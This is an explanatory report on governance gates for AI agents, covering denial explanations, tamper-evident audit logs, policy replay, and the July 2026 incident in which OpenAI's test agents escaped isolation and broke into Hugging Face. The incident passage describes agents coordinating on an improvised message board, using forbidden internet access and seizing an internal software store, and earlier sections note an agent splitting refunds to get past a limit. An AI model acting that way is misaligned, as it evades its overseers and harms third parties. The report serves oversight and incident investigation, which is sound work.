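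Checking whether an explanation gave a true reason scored 0.93 on the small models' explanations of single-reason denials. On denials with several reasons it scored 0.49, both for the small models and for all 20 models together. The hitting-set result predicts this, because a true reason helps the requester only if no independent reason still blocks the action. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37 per cent would have left the requester blocked.

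Asking a language model to judge correctness worked little better. Three models rated samples of 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5. They gave 84 to 89 per cent a 4 or 5 for correctness, and these ratings scored between 0.56 and 0.62 at identifying the useful explanations. The models also judged whether the request would pass if the person changed exactly the facts named as reasons. On this question, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. A company that relies on a judge should therefore ask it about the outcome, after first testing it on cases where a program has computed the right answer.

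### Getting better explanations

The easiest improvement was to add one sentence to the prompt: "Name every rule or missing permission that causes the denial, not only one." The share of explanations that gave recourse rose by 14 to 61 percentage points for every open model that had started below 90 per cent. Gemma-3-12B rose from 23 to 84 per cent. The commercial models gained at most five points because they had little room to improve. The explanations became longer and contained more irrelevant facts, and the small models still succeeded in only 43 per cent of cases with four or more reasons for the denial. Asking three of the small models what the person would need to change, without asking for every reason, made almost no difference.

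The way the gate is described to a model also affects the model's explanations. In a separate test on GlassGate, Arunkumar told the models either that the first matching rule decides or that every matching rule applies independently. The verdicts were the same in both versions. Qwen3-14B's explanations gave recourse in 50 per cent of cases with the first description and 89 per cent with the second. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 75 to 100 per cent, while Llama-3.1-8B's did not improve. A company whose gate stops at the first match could still describe the rules as independent when it asks a model for an explanation.

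An explanation may cover the right facts and still give bad advice. Arunkumar asked three small models to write exactly what the person should change, extracted the proposed values and ran the altered requests through the rules. More than 80 per cent of the explanations contained a usable change, but only 17 to 21 per cent got the request allowed. Changing the facts they gave as reasons could have led to a pass in 25 to 34 per cent of cases. When 13 models wrote to the requester with no length limit, their advice worked as written in 8 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Nobody checked by hand how accurately the software extracted the proposed changes, so these figures are less certain than the others.

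A company that owns the gate can compute the reasons for a block itself instead of leaving them to a language model. When Arunkumar put every computed reason into the prompt, the same three small models gave recourse in 95 per cent of cases on average. When the prompt contained a minimal change but no new values, their advice worked as written in only 30 to 69 per cent of cases. A program should therefore supply the new values too, such as "original account, K-4471". Before the message goes out, the gate can check that the request would pass with the proposed changes.

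None of these tests used human readers. Arunkumar asked six language models to read an explanation and choose which facts to change. Their choices covered every reason in at most 4 per cent of trials when the explanation gave one reason, and in 11 to 96 per cent when it gave all of them. Human readers may do better or worse, and real applicants also have to carry out the change.

### Rules arranged for useful denials

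Searching a large policy for a useful change can take time. *EXTree* (Chowdary and Sural, 2026) makes such a change easy to find by arranging the rules in a tree. Each level tests one attribute, such as role, department or clearance, and each complete path ends in a permission. A request follows the branches that match it. If no branch matches at some point, the request is denied, and the program searches outward from that point for a nearby permission.

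Each attribute has a number for how hard it is to change. In one example, completing a training course is 20 and changing role is 80. The tree tests the attributes that are hardest to change first, so a request that fails has usually already matched on role and similar attributes, and the nearest permissions differ from it in attributes that are easier to change.

On an artificial policy with 2,000 rules, the program used this arrangement to find a change for every denied request, in 2.2 milliseconds on average. With the usual tree, which first tests the attributes that split the rules most evenly, it found a change for only 80 per cent of denied requests and took about 24 milliseconds. The usual tree's suggestions were also harder to follow, averaging seven changes per request compared with four for the new arrangement. On a smaller artificial policy, the program found no changes within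 the search limits using the usual tree, but found them for 95 per cent of denied requests using the new arrangement. The order of the tests had little effect on how long the gate took to evaluate a request.

The advantage was much smaller on a healthcare policy with six rules, where both trees produced a change for every denial. Chowdary and Sural's method also supports only rules that permit actions. To use it, the shop would have to add the conditions of F1, F2 and F3 to both P1 and P2. The shop would also have to set its own costs, and if it guessed wrongly, the program would recommend changes that nobody can make.

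### Refusals that an agent can act on

When a gate blocks a call, the agent receives the refusal first, and a useful reason may help it find a permitted way to complete the task. In the airline tests by Reddy and colleagues, a blocked agent received a structured reason instead of the tool's result and could then replan. An agent using gpt-4o-mini attempted 50 tasks five times each, with and without gates, while another model played the customer. A run succeeded if the airline's database ended in the correct state.

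The gates rejected 132 calls, spread over 83 of the 250 runs. They raised the success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7 to 51.7 per cent, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26 per cent of the tasks in all five attempts with gates, compared with 8 per cent without them. A more capable model, gpt-5.2, improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

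It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the reasons. Reddy and colleagues did not compare them with a plain "denied", and blocking a wrong cancellation can rescue a task even if the agent learns nothing. Agents also don't always recover from a refusal; on one task the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five times. In a separate retail test, an error in a gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. An agent that follows the advice and still fails can't tell that the gate is at fault, so the governance layer should pass the task to a person after a few refusals.

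These gates return only the first rejection. Sending all the reasons at once would save attempts, but there may be some that the agent or the customer shouldn't learn.

### Who learns the reasons

A full explanation reveals part of the policy. Suppose the gate blocks request C with the message "support staff may refund up to 500 euros without a manager's approval". The agent could split the refund into payments of 500 and 400 euros. Both would pass, because the customer has had only two refunds and F2 applies from four. An agent trying to complete its task might do this without bad intent.

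Hiding the limit would not prevent it. The agent could ask for 900, 800, 700 and 600 euros, and then find that 500 passes. The shop would do better to limit the total refunded per order and watch the audit trail for a series of denials with falling amounts. Secrecy helps more when a rule depends on the requester not knowing about it. For example, a fraudster who learns that the shop has flagged one account can open another.

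*Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia and Sampemane, 2004) describes Know, a system designed to help people whose access depends on changing circumstances, such as the time of day, without exposing confidential rules. Know represents the access rules as a decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no tests, and uses cost functions to choose relevant advice on how to get access. It gives only the advice permitted by a second policy, called a meta-policy, which controls what the system may disclose.

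Chowdary and Sural measured how such restrictions limit the advice a program can give about denied requests. They hid a growing share of the conditions in one artificial policy, and their program could not suggest changes that depended on a hidden condition. With a fifth of the conditions hidden, it still found a change that would get each denied request allowed. With half hidden, it found one for 53 per cent of them, and with 70 per cent or more hidden, it found none. The changes it still found were also harder to make on average. A company should therefore hide only the few conditions that need to be hidden.

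The shop's meta-policy could let auditors see every rule result and support staff see everything except fraud review details. For request B, staff would see both obstacles and the date the refund count drops below four. The agent should receive only what the customer may know, because it may repeat anything it has read and a manipulative customer can ask it to. It could receive the same two obstacles and the date, but never a fraud flag.

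Leaving out a reason makes the advice misleading again. If request B's customer also had a fraud flag, correcting the account and waiting would not be enough. Arunkumar recommends that explanations of benefit decisions either name every reason or state that more than one applies, since people lose time and money on each failed application. The shop could add "other checks may also apply" to its refusals, but it would have to include the sentence in every refusal, or customers could work out that it means a fraud flag.

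The decision record should contain the full reasons for the block as well as the message each person or agent received. If a customer complains that they followed the shop's advice and were refused again, the auditor can see whether the shop withheld a reason on purpose, the explanation was wrong, or the facts changed between the two requests.

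## Protecting the record against alteration

An auditor can use the record to settle a complaint only if nobody has changed it since the gate wrote it. Suppose an employee pays out a 900-euro refund that the gate denied, then edits the record to show a manager's approval and the verdict "allow". An auditor who reapplied the rules to the edited record would also get "allow" and find nothing wrong. Software can't fully prevent such edits, because somebody always controls the computer that stores the log. But engineers can make the log tamper-evident, meaning that an auditor can detect later changes.

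### Who might alter it

The agent is the easiest party to guard against. If it can only send requests to the gate, and has no access to the files where the gate stores its records, it cannot change those records.

An intruder who takes over the gate's server is harder to deal with, because they can then make the gate write anything. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) therefore claim only that their prototype log for agents, *Agent Flight Recorder*, protects entries written before the break-in.

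Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) notes in *NovaFabric* that the tools companies normally use to trace their agents keep the traces in ordinary databases, where an administrator can change or delete an entry without leaving a sign. He checked the documentation of eleven such tools in June 2026 and found none that made stored traces tamper-evident.

The last party is the operator, here the shop itself. It employs the administrators, runs the software and usually holds the keys, so a method that stops a dishonest employee may not stop the operator. It may also have the strongest motive to alter the record, which documents its own conduct.

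### A chain of hashes

In a hash chain, the hash of each record covers the record's content and also the hash of the record before it. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed mandates on agents, uses this formula:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ∥ *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the new record, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ∥ means that the two are joined together, and H is the hash function. A log of three refund decisions could look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

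| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 euros, allow | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 900 euros, deny | 7c1e | b40a |
| 3 | 120 euros, allow | b40a | 39d5 |

An administrator changes "deny" to "allow" in record 2. The auditor recomputes that record's hash and gets e29f, but record 3 still contains the original hash, b40a, so record 2 must have changed.

A careful administrator would also write e29f into record 3. The hash of record 3 then changes from 39d5 to, say, 81c6, and the administrator stores that too. The chain is consistent again because record 3 is the last record. In a longer log the administrator would have to recompute every later hash, but a computer can do a million of them in seconds. Only somebody who had noted 39d5 before the change could detect it.

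Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a hash chain on an artificial log of 10,000 events. They edited or deleted a single event at each of ten positions, and the check caught nine of the ten, missing only the change to the last event, which has no successor. It also caught every swap of two events. These results apply to somebody who changes one entry without recomputing the later hashes.

### Signatures and shared keys

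Digital signatures make it harder to alter the chain undetected. The gate signs each record with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce new signatures. An administrator without the private key can still recompute the hashes but cannot sign the altered records.

Some products use a shared secret key instead. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit can save its audit log to a file in which every entry carries a code computed from the entry's content and a secret key that the operator chooses. An intruder who gets the file but not the key can't compute a valid code for a false entry. However, anyone who checks the codes needs the same key, and could use it to forge entries. An auditor who has the key can confirm that a key holder wrote the log, but the shop also holds the key and could have written the log long after the events it describes.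 Without the key, the auditor has to trust the shop that the codes are correct.

The auditor can check a true signature without being able to forge it, but the shop can still sign whatever it likes. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's prototype rejected all three kinds of tampering he tried, but he warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

Signing protects a log better when someone other than the log's owner holds the signing key. Amazon signs summaries of the activity logs it keeps for cloud customers, so a customer who edits those logs cannot produce a matching signed summary. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that this protection fails if Amazon is a party to a dispute.

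*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a design that puts two signatures on every decision. After the governance layer has evaluated an action, the agent signs a receipt containing the action, the policy versions and each policy's result. The governance service then signs the receipt, the agent's signature and the final verdict together. If the service later changed the amount of a refund in the receipt, the agent's signature would no longer match. An auditor can also fetch the policy versions listed in the receipt and evaluate the action again.

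The second signature adds the most protection when different organisations hold the two keys, for example when a supplier runs the agent and the shop runs the gate. If the shop holds both keys, it can sign a false receipt with both. Kaul and colleagues assume that nobody has stolen the keys, that every action passes through the service, and that the receipts go into a tamper-evident, append-only log. The design therefore still needs one of the other methods to protect that log. The paper describes a benchmark for testing AgentBound but leaves the results for a later release.

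### Merkle trees

Checking one record in a hash chain against the latest hash requires all the records that came after it. Checking the first of a million 2-kilobyte records requires about 2 gigabytes of data, most of it about other customers.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. With four records, the software combines the hashes of records 1 and 2 into one hash, does the same for records 3 and 4, and then combines those two results into a single hash called the root. To prove that record 1 is in the log, the shop supplies the record, the hash of record 2 and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. The auditor hashes record 1, combines the result with each supplied hash in turn, and checks that the final hash equals the root. The auditor sees only hashes of the other three records.

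Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records, so a proof for a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes, or about 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A similar short proof shows that today's log begins with exactly the same records as yesterday's.

Zhang built a log of this kind in *Right to History* (2026) for people who run agents on their own computers. Every action goes through a program called the PunkGo kernel, which checks whether the agent may take it and adds it to a Merkle tree. Proofs for a log of 10,000 entries contained 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, as the theory predicts. Producing one took 19 milliseconds because the software first loaded every hash in the log. Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries because adding them took too long. The proofs stay small in a long log, but this implementation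 would need more work before a busy company could use it.

To test the log, Zhang submitted five actions and then changed the third directly in the database. The altered record no longer matched the original root. This check works only if somebody has kept the original root, and a person with full control of the computer could rebuild the whole tree and present a new root. Zhang excludes such a person from the threat model, so the kernel protects the log from the agents but not from the computer's administrator.

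The kernel also doesn't log actions it rejects. Zhang reasons that the permanent log is for actions that took effect, and mentions logging rejections as a possible extension. By default, then, requests B and C would not appear in the shop's log, and nobody could explain the denials.

### A fingerprint held by somebody else

These methods all work much better if an outside party holds a copy of the log or at least its latest hash. If the shop emails the hash to its auditor every evening, it cannot rewrite Monday's refunds on Wednesday without causing a mismatch. A full copy also lets the auditor recover a record's original contents, while a hash shows only that something changed. But the hash is 32 bytes long and reveals no customer data, so the shop can send it every few minutes. Keeping the hash on another of the shop's own servers is not enough. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026)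 puts it, a log within the operator's own trust domain does not "remove the operator from the trust model".

Besides an auditor, the shop could use:

- a timestamping authority, which signs the root together with the current time;
- a transparency log, a public append-only list run by another organisation, like the ones that record the security certificates of websites;
- a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls.

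*Mandato* proposes timestamps from a provider qualified under EU law, because the law then presumes that the timestamped data are intact.

Agent Flight Recorder uses a blockchain. It groups events into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch, and combines the tree's root with the previous batch's result. It publishes only this combined value, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is the only one of these options that two organisations can use without first agreeing on whom to trust. A timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for organisations that already share an auditor. The researchers think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits. The shop and its auditor would probably not need a blockchain.

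Batch size determines how much of the log somebody could rewrite unnoticed. At one event per second and 100 events per batch, an intruder could alter at most the last 100 seconds. Publishing 100,000 events in batches of that size would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee network built on Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. With ten events per batch, the intruder could alter at most the last ten seconds, but the cost on the low-fee network rises to $22.95. These dollar amounts combine the computing work measured over 100 transactions on a test network with an assumed price for that work, so they will change with the market. An operator could also delay publication to gain time for alterations, which only somebody watching the schedule would notice.

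### Different logs for different readers

Even with a signed log and a Merkle tree, the shop could deceive its readers by keeping two versions of the log that are identical up to record 5,000 and differ afterwards. It could show the regulator a version in which the gate denied a large refund to the owner's brother, and show its bank one in which the refund passed with a manager's approval. Both versions have an unbroken chain and valid signatures, so neither the regulator nor the bank can find anything wrong in its own copy.

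The regulator and the bank would discover the deception as soon as they compared roots, because two logs of the same length with different roots cannot contain the same records. If one log were longer, they could ask the shop to prove that the longer log extends the shorter one, which the shop could not do.

Most readers never meet, so outside witnesses can compare roots for them. Each witness keeps the last root it saw from the shop and adds its signature to a new one only after the shop proves that the new log extends the old one. A reader who accepts only roots signed by several witnesses can be fairly confident that other readers have the same log, unless the shop has persuaded those witnesses to cheat.

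On a computer with a single user, nobody else sees the roots. Zhang's kernel can export signed roots for publication, but the prototype has no outside party to receive them. In Agent Flight Recorder, the blockchain serves as the witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues split a log at ten positions and compared the false branches with the published values. They detected all ten, none of which they would have detected without the published values. The reader must still know which blockchain account belongs to the shop, since a shop with two accounts could publish two histories.

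### Logging inside protected hardware

Outside witnesses can show that the shop changed its log later, but not that the gate's software wrote an accurate entry in the first place. Hardware attestation helps with this. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner cannot read or modify. The processor can also issue a signed report containing a hash of the program. A remote auditor can compare that hash with the hash of the gate's published version to tell whether the shop is running a modified one. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones already use these protected areas for fingerprint and face recognition, and that cloud providers rent them out as "confidential computing".

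*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system for companies that don't trust their cloud provider. Omega runs the agents, the language model, the gate and the log in protected processors and graphics chips. The provider still controls the disks, so it could attempt a rollback attack, replacing the log with yesterday's copy to remove today's entries. The old copy's hashes and signatures would be valid because the copy is genuine. Omega therefore gives each entry a number from a protected counter that never goes backwards. If the counter stands at 5,200 and the log ends at 5,000, entries are missing.

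Omega also returns the relevant log entries to the user with each result. The user then has their own copy, which makes it easier to prove that someone later altered the log.

Attestation, which checks the hardware, took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the language model and 1.6 seconds for an agent, though Omega can reuse many of these results. Confirming a request's input and output added about 0.2 seconds. Each turn of an agent's work took 36 per cent longer on average than in ordinary containers, where the graphics chip runs without protection. The evaluation has no separate figure for the log.

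Bodea and colleagues used a proof tool to verify the attestation protocol, but the prototype they measured lacked two of the design's protections: the separation of privilege levels inside the protected area and the verified start-up. They assume that the hardware works as its makers promise, so the shop's auditor would be trusting AMD and Nvidia instead of the cloud provider. They also exclude physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

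### The four designs compared

| Design | Whom it is meant to stop | What the researchers tested | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBound | anyone without both signing keys | nothing yet | none reported |
| PunkGo kernel | an untrusted agent | an altered record, forbidden actions, Merkle proofs | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action, about 400 actions a second |
| Agent Flight Recorder | an intruder, or an operator who rewrites published history | edits, deletions, swaps and split logs | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, plus publication |
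| Omega | the cloud provider | speed, the attestation protocol, blocking of malicious tool calls | seconds for attestation, 40 milliseconds per policy check |

Zhang's time includes checking the action and saving it to disk, while Agent Flight Recorder's covers only recording. In the same test as Agent Flight Recorder, an unprotected log took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. With Agent Flight Recorder, one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds, because it completed a batch and the software had to prepare the data for publication. The workload was mostly artificial, with 38 events from real coding agents as a check.

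For the shop, the time any of these systems takes to record an action would be small next to the seconds a language model needs to respond. The more important difference is whom each system relies on. The PunkGo kernel requires an honest administrator, AgentBound requires an honest holder of at least one key, and Agent Flight Recorder requires an outsider who actually compares the log with the published values.

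### Missing events and false facts

A hash chain can't reveal a refund that bypassed the gate, because that refund never had a decision record and so no hash is missing. An intact chain of 10,000 records looks the same whether 10,000 or 10,001 refunds took place. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, separates integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries, from completeness, meaning that every event has an entry. *Mandato* says that an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity without trusting the operator", but an auditor can verify completeness only for entries that were once in the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. They suggest that attested hardware could make the recorder harder to bypass, because an auditor could check that the program passing on the tool calls was the published one, but they haven't built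 this.

Finding missing events requires a record written by someone else, such as the payment system's log. Such a record can also reveal a policy violation, as in a worked example by Zhao that uses records invented for teaching. A firm's policy requires a person to approve each outgoing email with an attachment through a separate authorisation server. The agent's log shows that a user clicked a confirmation in the chat window, and the mail gateway's log shows that the email was sent. The authorisation server's log has no approval for it, so the email broke the policy. The agent's log was signed and chained, but those protections would not have detected the violation.

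An unaltered record can also be false from the start. If the refund ledger gave the gate a count of two when the true count was five, the gate signs and chains the wrong number. In the PunkGo kernel, an agent that runs a command reports the result itself, and the kernel checks the report's format but not whether the result exists. Protected hardware doesn't change this. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that it will "faithfully execute whatever code it is given". If the published version of the gate has a fault that drops some denials, attestation proves only that the shop was running that faulty version.

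### Permanent records and the deletion of personal data

A tamper-evident log conflicts with a customer's right to have personal data deleted. If the hashes cover the full records and the shop deletes the record for request A, nobody can recompute that record's hash, and the next link in the chain looks like tampering.

The usual remedy is to store the content separately from its hash. Agent Flight Recorder chains only short entries, each with a hash of the content, a time, the tool's name and a few identifiers. The content is in a separate encrypted store, where the shop can delete it without invalidating the chain, because the hash is still in place. Only the combined values go on the blockchain, where nothing can be deleted.

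Each event has its own encryption key, so an auditor investigating three refunds out of a thousand can receive just three keys. Destroying a key should also make every copy of the content unreadable, including copies in old backups. But the software computes the event keys from a batch key, and the batch key from a single master secret. If the shop destroys an event's key but keeps the batch key, it can compute the event's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the shop to destroy or replace the batch key, which affects every event in the batch. Even that isn't enough while the master secret exists, because under their formula the shop can use it to recompute the same batch key.

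The remaining hash may also identify the customer if the content is easy to guess, as account numbers are. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random number to the content before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the content. But the time and the tool's name stay in the chain, and combined with the payment system's log, they may still identify the customer. Partly for this reason, Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

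Auditors object that, after the deletion, they can confirm that the gate recorded something at 10:42 on 14 May, but not that the refund was 480 euros or why it passed. The shop could reduce this loss by hashing the customer's details separately from the amount, the role and the rule results. It could then delete the name and account number and keep most of the explanation. However, F1 would still need the keyed hashes of the two account numbers, which may count as personal data.

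Some information never needs to enter the permanent log. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system removes passwords and similar secrets before it seals a record, and adds a signed statement that it did so. After he repaired its rules, it removed all 14 types of planted credentials and left nine harmless lookalikes in place. The shop can't remove the refund count or the fraud flag, because the gate's verdict depends on them. Zhang suggests that a legal duty to keep logs may override a request to delete such data, but offers no full legal analysis.

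## Using the records to adjust rules and investigate incidents

The shop keeps decision records to explain past refunds, but it can also use them to test a rule before introducing it. Suppose the shop wants to lower P1's limit from 500 to 400 euros, so that support staff need a manager's approval for larger refunds. It should first find out how many refunds the lower limit would stop, and how many of those the shop would have wanted to pay.

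### Trying out a rule without enforcing it

Linux administrators and web developers have long tried out security rules by logging what the rules would block. SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, has a permissive mode that logs the operations its policy forbids but still allows them. An administrator can apply this mode to the whole computer or to one type of program. Websites can do the same with a content security policy, which lists the sources from which a page may load scripts and other content. If a site marks the policy as report-only, browsers load everything as before and report what the policy would have blocked. The site can enforce one policy while it tests a stricter one.

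Amazon's AgentCore has two settings of this kind, both called LOG_ONLY. One, described in AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*, applies to the whole policy engine and suits a company that has just installed its gate. While it is on, no rule blocks anything, whatever the rule's own setting. The other, described in AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, applies to a single rule. The engine evaluates the draft rule and logs the result while the existing rules stay in force, so the shop could test its lower limit without switching off its fraud checks.

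An operator has to know where to look for the results. In Kanno's test, the 2,000-dollar refund went through because the whole engine was in log-only mode, and its entry in the ordinary application log had the same wording as the entry for a permitted 500-dollar refund. The "DENY" appeared only in a separate trace, next to a field showing that the engine was in that mode.

For a single draft rule, AgentCore counts matches, where the rule applied to a request, and decision flips, where it would have changed the verdict. A draft rule against refunds above 400 euros would match request C, which was for 900, but would not flip the verdict because the gate already blocks that request. AWS recommends watching the flip count. If it stays at zero, enforcing the rule should not block the company's current traffic.

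However, the shop would get a meaningless zero if it drafted the new limit the obvious way, by copying P1 and changing 500 to 400. The engine evaluates a draft together with the rules in force, including the old P1, which still permits everything up to 500 euros. The copy would therefore never flip a verdict, no matter how many refunds the real change would block. The shop has to write the draft as a forbidding rule instead, such as "no refund above 400 euros without a manager's approval". The rule needs the exception for approvals because it would otherwise override P2.

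AgentCore also evaluates each draft separately, so a company that tests two at once doesn't see their combined effect. A second metric shows when the engine could not finish evaluating the drafts, and the shop should check it before trusting a zero.

### Replaying old refunds under a new limit

In log-only mode, the shop has to wait a month to see a month of refunds. Replay is faster because a program re-evaluates the requests and facts in existing decision records under the changed rules. Replay works only if the records contain every fact the new rule tests. The shop's gate has never looked up the age of a customer's account, so the shop would have to test a rule about account age in log-only mode.

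In this example with invented figures, the shop replays 10,000 refunds that its gate allowed, with P1's limit lowered to 400 euros. The new limit blocks 600 of them, all between 400 and 500 euros and without a manager's approval. Reviewers read the 600 records and judge 30 refunds improper, for instance because the customer never returned the goods.

| Result of the replay (invented figures) | Number |
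|---|---|
| Refunds replayed | 10,000 |
| Newly blocked | 600 |
| Improper refunds caught | 30 |
| Proper refunds stopped | 600 − 30 = 570 |
| Proper refunds stopped for each improper one caught | 570 ÷ 30 = 19 |

Whether 19 to 1 is acceptable depends on how much it costs the shop to stop a proper refund. If the improper refunds averaged 450 euros, the new limit would have saved 30 × 450 = 13,500 euros, or about 24 euros for each of the 570 proper refunds it would also have stopped. The rule saves money only if stopping a proper refund costs less than that on average. A manager's approval might take three minutes and cost a couple of euros, but a customer who gives up and shops elsewhere could cost far more.

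The replay doesn't show how many improper refunds the new limit would miss. To estimate that, reviewers could also read a random 470 of the other 9,400 refunds, or one in 20. If they found six improper ones, there would be about 120 among the 9,400, and the new limit would catch only 30 of about 150 improper refunds, or a fifth. An estimate based on six cases is rough, but it would suggest that the amount is a poor sign of an improper refund and that the shop should look for a better rule. If the two groups were mixed before the review, reviewers wouldn't know which refunds the new rule would block, so they couldn't judge those more harshly. For setting a content filter's threshold, AWS similarly recommends sampling requests with low and middling scores as well as high ones.

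Replay is less informative about loosening a rule. If the shop considered raising the limit from 500 to 600 euros, it could replay the denied requests between those amounts. But staff who know the limit may never have submitted such requests, or may have reduced them to stay within it. A cluster of passed refunds just under 500 euros would hint that they reduced some. The higher limit would therefore probably allow more extra refunds than the replay shows.

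### After the first changed verdict

A replay is accurate only if every recorded request would still have arrived under the different rules. This is usually close enough to true for separate customers, but not when one action leads to another. Suppose the agent looks up an order, refunds 450 euros, and then emails the customer to confirm the payment. Under the new limit, the gate would block the refund. The replay would still evaluate the email, although the agent would have had no payment to confirm. The agent might instead have asked a manager for approval, offered a voucher or given up.

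The facts in later records can be wrong for the same reason. For example, a customer might have received refunds of 450, 90, 60 and 40 euros this month and then asked for a fifth, which F2 blocked because the count had reached four. If the new limit had stopped the first refund, the count would have been three and the fifth would have passed. A program could correct for this by recalculating the count. But the agent might have split the 450 euros into payments of 400 and 50, both within the new limit. The count would then have reached four one request earlier, and F2 would have blocked the refund of 40 euros. The records can't show which of these would have happened, so the shop doesn't know whether the replay overstates or understates the number of blocks.

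Log-only mode has the same weakness. In SELinux's permissive mode, a program that enforcement would have stopped at a folder goes on to open the files inside. The log then records denials for those files, which the program would never have reached under enforcement.

The safest approach is to replay each session only up to the first changed verdict and mark everything after it as unknown. The shop would then report 600 newly blocked refunds and the number of later actions marked unknown.

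A simulation can fill in some of what is left out. The shop could rerun its agent from the point of the block, with imitation tools and a language model playing the customer, much as Reddy and colleagues did with their airline help desk. It would need many runs because the agent may act differently each time. If the agent splits refunds in some of them, the shop has found a gap to close before it changes the limit. Shavit's replay of logged attacks could not have found such a gap, because it assumed that a blocked agent would not try another way to get the same result.

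Finding no problem in a simulation is weaker evidence, because the imitation customer may accept a voucher that a real one would refuse, and an agent can behave very differently in slightly different surroundings. In a test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, its models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions instead of the usual research set-up. A shop that simulates its agent with last month's instructions may therefore get results that don't apply to the agent it uses now. After the simulation, the shop could enforce the new limit for a small random share of refunds and compare them with the rest, the only one of these methods that involves real customers.

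### The Hugging Face breach

The 2026 incidents show how much investigators can learn from whatever records exist. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, including one that reviews risky tool calls before they run. The incident therefore shows what investigators can learn from activity logs, messages and transcripts of what the agents did, but it is only indirect evidence about a gate's decision records.

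OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 lists several occasions on which its staff had part of the evidence before the breach.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| around 26 May | an OpenAI team observes an agent using an improvised message board and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | a monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
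| 5 July | after an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software store; OpenAI takes it offline and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses a breach by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | another alert at OpenAI leads responders to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face breach |

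OpenAI made the connection nine days after the breach began and 23 days after the June alert. Missing records did not cause most of this delay. The monitoring tool had raised the alert, and responders had found the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

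Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, using language models to sort its security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its analysis agents worked through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, where people would usually have taken days. The agents reconstructed the sequence of events and identified which credentials the attacker had touched. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later account with about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face recovered these from the attacking agents' logs on an outside computing service and matched them to its own platform logs.

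Even with all this, Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents they were until it and OpenAI combined their records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the same credentials. Both investigations had also come across the same outside account.

OpenAI says its present monitoring system, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is a kind of replay that largely avoids the problem of later steps, because it concerns the first alert, before any intervention could have changed the agents' behaviour. But OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless runs the system would also have flagged, the equivalent of the 570 proper refunds. Also, the people who received the 27 June alert let the test continue. OpenAI now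 expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### What the investigators lacked

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

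METR had earlier set out what such an investigation should establish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions, and most of them concern information a company can store beforehand.

| Question | What would answer it | What METR had |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | the agent's version in every record | enough to attribute about 95% of the agents to an internal model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol |
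| In what order did things happen? | a time for every action | start and end times only, so it had to estimate the rest |
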